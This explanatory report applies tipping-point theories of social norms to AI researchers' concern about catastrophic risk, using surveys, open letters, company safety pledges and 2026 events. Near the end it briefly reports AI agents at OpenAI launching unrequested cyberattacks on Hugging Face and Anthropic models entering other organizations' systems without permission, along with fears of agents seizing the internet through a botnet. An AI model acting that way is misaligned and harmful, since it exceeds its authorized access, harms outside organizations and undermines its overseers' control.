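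People also give some neighbors more weight than others. Suppose 48 people out of 100 have joined, and someone with a threshold of 50 percent has not. He has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and he counts each friend twice. To him it looks as though 63 out of 120 have joined, or 52.5 percent, so he joins too. Similarly, a researcher whose close colleagues all worry about AI risk may feel that the whole field has tipped when only his own circle has.

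### Why private concern can stay hidden

Granovetter took thresholds as given, but Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explained where some of them come from. He argued that some revolutions surprised everyone because people who disliked their government hid their dislike while the opposition looked weak. He called this preference falsification.

In Kuran's model, a person choosing a side weighs his reputation against his integrity. Supporting the larger side brings more approval, but saying what one doesn't believe is unpleasant. He ignores the effect on who governs, because his own voice makes almost no difference to it. Let x, between 0 and 1, measure how much he privately wants change, and let S be the share of people who publicly support it. He sides with the opposition when

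R₁(S) + N(x) > R₀(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

R₁ is the reputational reward for siding with the opposition, R₀ is the reputational reward for siding with the government, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. All three functions rise with the number in brackets. As S grows, the left side rises and the right side falls, so a person who stays quiet at first may switch once S is high enough. That switching point is their threshold in Granovetter's sense, and it is lower for people who privately want change more strongly.

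Discontent can therefore build for years without anyone seeing it. Each disappointment raises x and lowers people's thresholds a little, but nobody acts differently until the thresholds are close enough together for each person who acts to prompt the next, and a small event starts the chain. In the crowd that stalled at one rioter, the riot would spread if one of the two people with threshold 2 became slightly bolder.

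Kuran's main case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive it. In December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere he could live after April, when his permission to stay in France would run out. Afterwards, people easily explained the revolution as a result of corruption, police brutality and bad economic policy. Kuran argues that people voiced these grievances openly only once it was safe, which made the outcome look inevitable in hindsight.

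The theory is attractive but hard to test, because almost any sudden change fits a story about hidden preferences. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations to test whether Kuran's mechanism can account for cascades that are possible but rare. Because such cascades are rare, the same hidden discontent must often have led to nothing, so its presence alone doesn't show that one is coming.

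Applied to AI, the theory would imply that many researchers were already worried when their colleagues did not take the subject seriously, and that Hinton and Bengio made the worry easier to admit. The best evidence for this would be anonymous surveys from before 2023. Recollections are less reliable, because once a view becomes respectable, people have a reason to say they always held it. Preference falsification can also lead people to overstate their concern. Where concern is the accepted view, a researcher who thinks the danger is fanciful may sign a statement to avoid an argument.

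### How large a minority does it take?

Granovetter's crowd was hypothetical. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, studied real groups in which they could control the size of the minority. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random within a group, showed both the same photograph of a face, and asked each to type a name for it. Partners earned money if they typed the same name and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choice and their partner's, and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

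The researchers then added confederates who always typed a different name. They compared five pairs of groups. In each pair, one group had a minority below 25 percent and the other had one at 25 percent or above. The smaller minorities, the largest of which was 21 percent, all failed, and on average only 6 percent of the ordinary participants in those groups were using the new name at the end. All five larger minorities succeeded, including one of exactly 25 percent. With minorities of 25 to 27 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the others adopted the new name. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

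Even the weakest of the minorities that failed won some converts, but all of those converts went back to the old name. This is probably because participants relied on memory. In the model that best fitted their behavior, people chose the name that had worked best in roughly their last dozen meetings. Someone who met several confederates in a row would switch to the new name and pass it on for a while. If there were too few confederates, that person would soon meet enough users of the old name to switch back. Counts of early converts to a new norm can therefore mislead, because people can adopt and abandon it for a long time without any lasting growth in support.

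Centola and colleagues warn against treating their well-known figure of 25 percent as universal. Their participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they earned money for matching. Outside the experiment, people have emotional commitments to the way they do things. When the researchers added a bias toward the old convention to their model, the minority needed to overturn it was only slightly larger, but this was a calculation, not an experiment. A participant also loses nothing by changing a name once others have changed it, whereas an AI company that delays a model loses revenue no matter how many rivals approve. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how researchers talk about risk than to whether companies will slow down.

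Other estimates vary widely. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, cite theoretical models with thresholds between 10 and 40 percent, accounts of women in leadership that put the figure at 30 to 40 percent, and accounts of political and linguistic change by minorities as small as 0.3 percent. In their own experiments, groups of AI agents running on the same language model played a similar naming game, and the threshold depended heavily on which two words were competing. In one population, a committed minority of 3 percent could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63 percent. For some pairs of words, no committed group of any size could bring about the change.

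The agents were software, not people, and their training had given them preferences among words. Still, the result is reason to doubt that a community has a single tipping point for every norm. AI companies might tip easily toward publishing safety policies but never toward pacing, whatever share of them supports it.

Flint and colleagues also found that an intermediate word could sometimes serve as a stepping stone to one that the agents would not adopt directly. This was uncommon. Fewer than a tenth of the routes with one intermediate word required less total commitment than the direct change. Flint and colleagues cite a study of people which suggests that an intermediate practice could help in a similar way, but could also become entrenched. Likewise, a company that has published a safety policy may find it easier to accept outside evaluators, or it may decide that it has already done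 enough.

### One third of states, or the ones that matter

One of Finnemore and Sikkink's two tentative hypotheses about international norms is that tipping rarely occurs before about a third of states have adopted the norm. By 1930, women could vote in twenty countries, roughly a third of the states then in existence, and rapid adoption followed. Support for the ban on landmines also grew rapidly after reaching about a third of states.

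Two cases are not many, and the suffrage figures need care. Researchers dated the turning point to 1930 by looking back at when the pattern of adoption had changed, so the same case cannot also test a prediction. If twenty countries were a third of the total, there were only about sixty states in 1930, fewer than the sixty-eight that had adopted suffrage by 1950. Some of the later adopters were therefore probably new states, which had no old voting law to repeal. Their adoption is still evidence of a norm, since their founders had come to see votes for women as part of a modern state, but adopting suffrage at founding is easier than persuading an established government to reverse itself. The AI equivalent would be a start-up that publishes a safety policy when it opens because that is what such companies do.

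The other hypothesis is that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm's purpose fails without it, so a country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. Moral standing can also make a state influential. Critical states are not always the most powerful ones. New Zealand, Australia and Finland led on women's suffrage, while Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. Finnemore and Sikkink add that a cascade needs the support of some critical states, but not all of them.

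For AI, identifying the critical actors is more useful than checking whether a third of all actors have adopted a norm. When Finland gave women the vote, Finnish women benefited regardless of what France did. But if one frontier company refuses to slow down, it could cause the disaster that the others slowed down to prevent. Nearly every frontier company is therefore critical to pacing, and little would be achieved if only a third of them slowed down. A holdout does less damage to the norm of publishing a safety policy, because the other companies' policies are still worth reading. The critical governments are those with authority over frontier companies, above all the United States and China. Endorsements from fifty countries without such companies might add to the pressure on these two but could not replace their consent.

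Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has criteria for predicting where, when or how a norm will tip. Granovetter's and Kuran's models suggest that better data would only partly help, because forecasting what the crowd in the square will do would require knowing each person's threshold almost exactly, and people have reasons to conceal theirs. An observer can more realistically hope to recognize tipping soon after it begins.

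### Three kinds of cascade

Rapid spread alone does not show that a norm is cascading, because beliefs can spread in the same way. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes two ways this happens. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a question adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. Suppose Ames says that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but believes Ames. Cotton would otherwise have dismissed the idea, but accepts it because Ames and Barr both do. By the time Entin hears of it, all his friends agree, and he assumes they can't all be wrong. In a reputational cascade, people repeat the common view to win approval, whether or not they believe it.

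An availability cascade combines the two. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A striking event gets people talking, the talk makes the danger easier to picture, and more people become alarmed or find it prudent to sound alarmed. Many doubters keep quiet because they would have to justify themselves at length, while people who agree would not. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists who try to start these cascades, whether for selfish or altruistic reasons.

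| Cascade | What spreads | Why people join | How it might look in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | A belief | They think others know better | A student worries because Hinton does |
| Availability | A belief that is easy to picture and awkward to deny | They learn from others and also want approval | After a frightening incident, doubters stop speaking up |
| Norm | A standard of behavior | They want to belong and to have others' respect | A company publishes a safety policy because its peers would disapprove if it didn't |

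The spread of a belief and the spread of a norm can reinforce each other. A frightening incident may convince more people that AI is dangerous, which makes it easier to criticize a company that skips its tests. But a norm can also spread among people who disagree about the danger, and a belief can spread without changing what anyone does. We cannot tell from speed alone which process lay behind an episode such as the AI companies' endorsements of September 2026.

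The speed at which a belief spreads is also weak evidence of whether it is true. Suppose 100 experts each receive a private hint about whether a technology is dangerous, and each hint is right two times in three. If they all voted by secret ballot, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. Now suppose they speak one after another, and each sides with the majority of the earlier statements and their own hint, trusting their own hint in a tie. If the first two agree, the third will agree too, even with a contrary hint, because that hint is outnumbered two to one. Everyone after that does the same. The remaining 98 opinions add no information, and the experts end up nearly unanimous but wrong one time in five.

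Kuran and Sunstein also argue, without the arithmetic, that wide agreement can rest on very little information, which makes it fragile. They regard the alarm over Love Canal, an American neighborhood contaminated by chemical waste, as a costly error of this kind. One resident who wept before television cameras had never analyzed a water sample and relied on her acquaintances and the news. By contrast, few Americans feared deer, though collisions with them killed about 100 people in 1996.

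As the deer suggest, people can also converge on ignoring a real danger. Computer scientists' near-silence about catastrophic risk in 2000 was no better evidence than a wave of alarm would have been, since each scientist may have taken his colleagues' silence to mean there was nothing to discuss. Kuran and Sunstein think that campaigns to raise an alarm often do good by forcing a debate on neglected problems. They also note that people with a lot of private information may resist an informational cascade. So the opinions of researchers who have examined the arguments and test results themselves deserve more weight than the number of people who share those opinions.

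### Signs of tipping

Any one of these signs could mislead, and a group may show several for one norm and none for another.

- Later adopters need less persuasion than earlier ones did. Researchers raise the subject without an invitation, new companies publish safety policies unprompted, and governments act without a campaign at home.
- The burden of explanation shifts. Skeptical researchers feel obliged to justify their doubts, and companies or governments that hold out offer excuses.
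- Researchers say much the same in anonymous surveys as under their own names. If they are far more worried in private, tipping may still lie ahead. If they are far less worried, some of the public concern is conformity.
- Adoptions follow one another, and later adopters refer to earlier ones, instead of all reacting at once to the same news or law.
- Critical actors join even when it costs them something. A leading company delays a profitable model, or the American or Chinese government accepts a limit on its own developers.
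- Adopters stay after attention fades. Researchers keep working on the problem, companies keep their commitments when a rival drops its own, and governments keep their rules after an election.

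## Has concern tipped among AI researchers?

Many AI researchers considered a catastrophe possible years before it was common to say so in public. The best evidence is a series of anonymous surveys that began in 2016, seven years before the open letters of 2023. The surveys show that researchers disagree widely and that few consider extinction their biggest worry.

### Three surveys with the same median

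The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group led by Katja Grace, who also wrote the MIRI study of the Asilomar conference on DNA. In 2016 and 2022 the group surveyed people who had recently published at two large machine learning conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with those from 2016.

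For one question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist some day. They then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents (share of those invited) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
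| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it at least a 10% chance | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting safety research to have more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Researchers' median estimate for an extremely bad outcome never changed. But between 2016 and 2022, they became less hopeful about an extremely good outcome, and the share who wanted society to give safety research higher priority rose by 19 percentage points. Only 167 people answered the question about safety research in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the rise is about four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

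Researchers' estimates of the chance of disaster fell slightly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even as public warnings multiplied. ChatGPT and the first two open letters about extreme risk all appeared in that period. The mean chance that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell, and so did the share who put it at 10 percent or more. They did expect powerful AI sooner. In 2022 they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060, and in 2023 they moved that date to 2047.

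Respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI could follow its instructions exactly and still miss what people meant. In 2023, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

### Wording and non-response

These percentages depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked some respondents directly for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean answer was 16.2 percent. The mean was 9 percent on the five-outcome question in the same survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 percent for extinction within 100 years. The medians varied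 less, at 5 or 10 percent. Another team surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019 and found a median of 2 percent for an extremely bad outcome. The difference between the two teams' results was larger than the change over seven years of AI Impacts surveys.

Thomas Dietterich was president of the main American association of AI scientists when he signed the mild open letter of 2015. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. This is a fair criticism of the questionnaire, but it can't explain the 5 percent median, because the direct question about extinction had the same median without including that assumption.

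Non-response is a harder problem. If only 15 percent of invited researchers responded and 70 percent of those want more safety research, we know that about one in ten of those invited wants it, but we don't know what the non-respondents think. AI Impacts paid participants and revealed little about the subject in the invitation, which should have kept worried people from responding at a higher rate than others. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI. The audience at a Harvard event on existential risk shows how much self-selection can matter. Before the event began, its members gave a median answer of around 50 percent to nearly the same question.

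The comparable results end in 2023. In a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace wrote that results from a 2024 wave "should be out soon", but none seem to have appeared.

### What the newer surveys add

The largest newer survey seems at first to contradict the older ones. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey in the summer of 2024. Of these, 7.6 percent started the questionnaire, and the analysis covers 4,260 of them. The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers by hand. They did not ask for probabilities, which they think hide researchers' uncertainty and diversity. Only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first,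 with 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Of the respondents, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, one of the team, concludes that the survey "suggests not". That is too strong, because the survey shows that catastrophe is seldom a researcher's chief worry, but not how many researchers think it possible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance can still name misinformation as the main worry, because misinformation is already here. Some researchers who fear losing control of AI would also have fallen under other headings, such as "alignment and control" (4 percent).

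*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closer to measuring a norm, because it asked what researchers ought to do. Seventy-eight percent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the two premises of the early argument for AI risk, and those least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may seek them out.

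For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier companies in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The worry is that AI systems could build better AI systems, which would build better ones still, faster than people could check them. University researchers were more skeptical than company researchers that progress would explode in this way. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the difference between the two groups also appears elsewhere.

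Opinion about the speed of AI development also seemed to have moved by late 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose slower, 27 percent the current speed and 39 percent faster. The questions differ, and the 2023 survey did not offer stopping as an option, so the size of the change is uncertain.

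### Four public statements

The Future of Life Institute published the first of the four, the pause letter, in March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. A professor who signed risked looking alarmist, while an employee of a leading laboratory would have been telling the company to stop its main work. Signing did not stop Musk from announcing a new AI company that July.

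Then, in May 2023, a nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on extinction. Because it contained no specific demands, the heads of all three companies could sign it alongside Hinton and Bengio. The company heads' signatures made it much safer for their employees to sign.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The company heads again did not sign. For a researcher at a company that openly aims to build superintelligence, signing meant asking for a ban on their employer's central project.

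The fourth statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from inside the companies. Its signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, saw the statement as a shift from voluntary commitments toward formal governance. The statement had 1,171 signatories in late July and later reached 1,386.

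The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Signing therefore carried little risk for an ordinary employee. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already said at the World Economic Forum in January that they favored a slower pace, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The statement's request is also addressed to a government, so no signatory had to criticize an employer. The list is long, but the signatories are still a minority of the companies' many thousands of employees, not all of whom are researchers.

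The four statements show a clearer change among insiders than among outsiders. In May 2023 insiders agreed only that the risk deserved priority. In July 2026 they asked for the means to slow down, though they did not ask any company to do so. Outsiders demanded a halt in 2023 and a ban in 2025, so the statements as a whole do not become steadily bolder.

### Did researchers change their minds?

The surveys suggest that AI researchers mostly did not change their minds about the danger itself. In summer 2022, before ChatGPT and the two letters of 2023, nearly half of respondents already gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

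The events of September 2026 fit the same explanation. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and his former employer OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. In posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. Others soon spoke up, including a researcher still working at Anthropic, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

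These figures made headlines, but they were not new. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of AI Impacts' respondents, depending on the question, had anonymously put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. The difference was that people at leading companies now gave such figures under their own names. Kuran's theory of hidden preferences predicts this pattern, though Coxon is the only source for his account of private conversations, and he had just left the company in anger.

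AI researchers do seem to have changed their views on what to do about the danger. Support for more safety research rose between 2016 and 2022, and support for slowing AI development probably rose after 2023. Both changes appear in surveys, where respondents have little reason to express views just to impress their colleagues.

The theory also depends on what researchers believe about one another, and there is little evidence about this. A 2022 survey asked researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences to give their own views and predict their colleagues' answers. According to Grace and colleagues, 36 percent of the 327 participants agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of nuclear war. But the survey covered only one branch of the field and came before the public warnings of 2023. AI Impacts asked a less direct question about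 how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" result from misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 55 percent said to a large extent or almost entirely, but 58 percent in the same survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Some respondents must therefore have taken the danger seriously while blaming most other people's worry on ignorance. They may have been thinking of the general public, but a scientist who holds this view has a good reason to keep quiet at work.

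*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) predicted that a survey of American and Chinese experts on AI's risks and remedies would find "no clear majority". This also suggests that specialists did not assume their colleagues agreed with them.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An anonymous survey can show researchers that many of their colleagues are worried, but a public list of names also shows which ones are worried and willing to say so. It can therefore bring people past the thresholds that Granovetter described.

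The list could also produce false agreement, since an Anthropic employee may sign because the chief executive did. An anonymous survey of staff at the frontier companies would show how common this is. The 25 interviews are a partial substitute, and they show serious concern about automated AI research among company researchers almost a year before the statement appeared.

### The unpersuaded

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists individual estimates of the risk from below 0.01 percent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. When estimates differ this much, a median of 5 percent reflects a divided field more than a shared belief.

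Many skeptics doubt that the dangerous kind of AI is coming. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the main American association of AI scientists, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the UCL survey itself, 5 percent of researchers who considered AGI inevitable worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. The second group was five times as likely to name hype as its main worry. This reason for doubt has since weakened. By July 2026, an OpenAI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could point to AI systems performing superhuman software engineering and "making frontier math breakthroughs".

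Others accept that AI will be powerful but worry about the people who use it. One respondent to the UCL survey was not afraid of a rogue superintelligence, but of bad actors, armies and greedy companies using much "more stupid" AI for their own benefit. Progress in AI doesn't remove this worry, and may strengthen it. A third group objects to the public debate. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices make researchers look more preoccupied with extinction than they are, and that policymakers should attend to harms that already concern the public.

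In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international group of AI researchers agrees on which safety problems deserve study, but not on which should come first.

### Concern and the four norms

Voicing concern has probably passed a tipping point inside the frontier companies. After Coxon resigned, colleagues at three companies spoke up within days, and there is no sign of a campaign to recruit them individually. Their public risk estimates resemble the anonymous ones from 2023, and senior scientists have signed under their own names. It is too early to tell whether they will keep speaking up once the attention fades.

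Concern has not tipped to the same degree in the wider profession. Most researchers think the risk deserves work, but university researchers are more skeptical, few researchers name catastrophe as their main worry, and doubters still feel free to dismiss the risk. Academics can now warn of extinction without seeming like cranks, but they are not obliged to.

For the four candidate norms, the test is whether researchers demand compliance from companies and criticize breaches.

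- **Testing before release.** Broad support for safety research suggests that most researchers would approve. None of these surveys asked whether releasing an untested model is wrong, so a verdict would be a guess.
- **Publishing a safety policy.** None of the four statements asks each company to publish one. If this norm has spread, researchers' open letters did little to spread it.
- **Outside scrutiny.** The pause letter called for outside experts to audit shared safety protocols, and the Singapore Consensus backs more transparency and reporting by frontier developers. Support looks broad, but there is no sign of a sudden rush.
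- **Pacing.** Support has grown fastest here and may now be a majority, but it has not tipped as a norm of conduct.

Coxon did criticize two companies by name for racing ahead, as people do when someone breaks a norm. *Pacing the Frontier*, by contrast, offers companies the excuse that competition makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist. Like the American officials who explained why they still needed landmines in Korea, the signatories recognize a standard that their employers do not yet meet.

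*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a way around the excuse. Researchers would pledge to leave capability work for some months, but only if enough of their peers at all the frontier companies did the same. Nobody would have to go first, which removes the problem that stalled Granovetter's second crowd. Those who pledged would still risk pay, projects and perhaps their jobs, so even a few hundred pledges would be better evidence of a pacing norm than 1,386 signatures on a request to the government.

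## What have the AI companies endorsed, and why?

AI companies had been signing safety pledges for three years by July 2026, when more than a thousand of their employees asked the US government for ways to slow the field down. Governments arranged most of these pledges, and the early ones committed the leading companies to little beyond what they already did. In September 2026, several company heads went further and publicly endorsed slowing down, but the accord their companies signed less than three weeks later did not mention it.

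### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the Biden White House. The most important was to test new models before release, with help from outside experts, for dangers such as helping someone design biological weapons. The companies also promised to share information about risks, protect the files that contain their unreleased models, encourage outsiders to report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study social harms, and apply AI to problems such as cancer. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best at the time.

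Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The growth from seven companies to sixteen resembles a cascade, but the White House recruited the newcomers, and several gave up almost nothing by joining because they built no frontier models.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how much risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. This is a conditional promise of pacing, although each company could set its own limit. The signatories included Samsung, the French company Mistral, two organizations from the United Arab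 Emirates and the Chinese company Zhipu. Nvidia and three others joined later.

Companies began publishing frameworks before they promised to do so. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the Seoul summit. No law required this, so it looks more like companies copying their peers than the White House batches do. The evidence is harder to interpret after 2025, when states began to require disclosure. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped to pass such laws in California, New York and Illinois.

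### The incident and the essay

In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of a security incident at OpenAI. A large group of the company's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Other AI companies have had incidents too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and a testing incident at Meta.

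Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic on September 8. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), about 100 million people saw his posts announcing it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

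Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

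He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own staff, with desks, badges and laptops. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.
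2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments have to help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. (Chatbot subscribers sued over the idea within a week.)
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through an international body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be hardest. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

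Amodei also wrote that he had not supported a pause earlier because slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for such dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he thought an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk.

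This is a good reason to expect more from a slowdown in 2026 than from one in 2023, but it doesn't show that the earlier one would have been useless. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter wanted companies to use the time to write shared safety protocols and governments to use it to set up oversight. Amodei now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too.

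### Nine hours and four days

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) traces the reaction on Saturday, September 12. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. About an hour later, Elon Musk, who heads the AI company formerly called xAI, shared it with the words "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote at 7 p.m. that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

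Berkowitz calls Musk's endorsement a shock because, Berkowitz says, Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 pause letter. Altman also accepted the first of Amodei's steps, embedded evaluators. He called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too.

The agreement did not extend to the whole industry. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that by September 16, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, had both opposed a coordinated slowdown. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but objected to a handful of companies controlling the effort.

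The two opponents argued differently. Zuckerberg wrote that every company already has the "responsibility and incentive" to move only as fast as it can train its models safely. He accepted that a company should pace itself for safety, and rejected only the claim that companies need to slow down together. Huang said a company should pace itself until it is confident of releasing something the market would appreciate, and that "we don't need any new laws". He thus treated pacing as a matter of ordinary product quality. If what people feel obliged to justify is a sign of a norm, Zuckerberg's answer is some evidence of a pacing norm, but Huang's is hardly any.

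### The White House accord

On September 29, both men signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Trump had just ordered the government to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The one-page text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company is to set up four layers of control and audit.

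- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
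- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They added that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, but said they would carry them out regardless.

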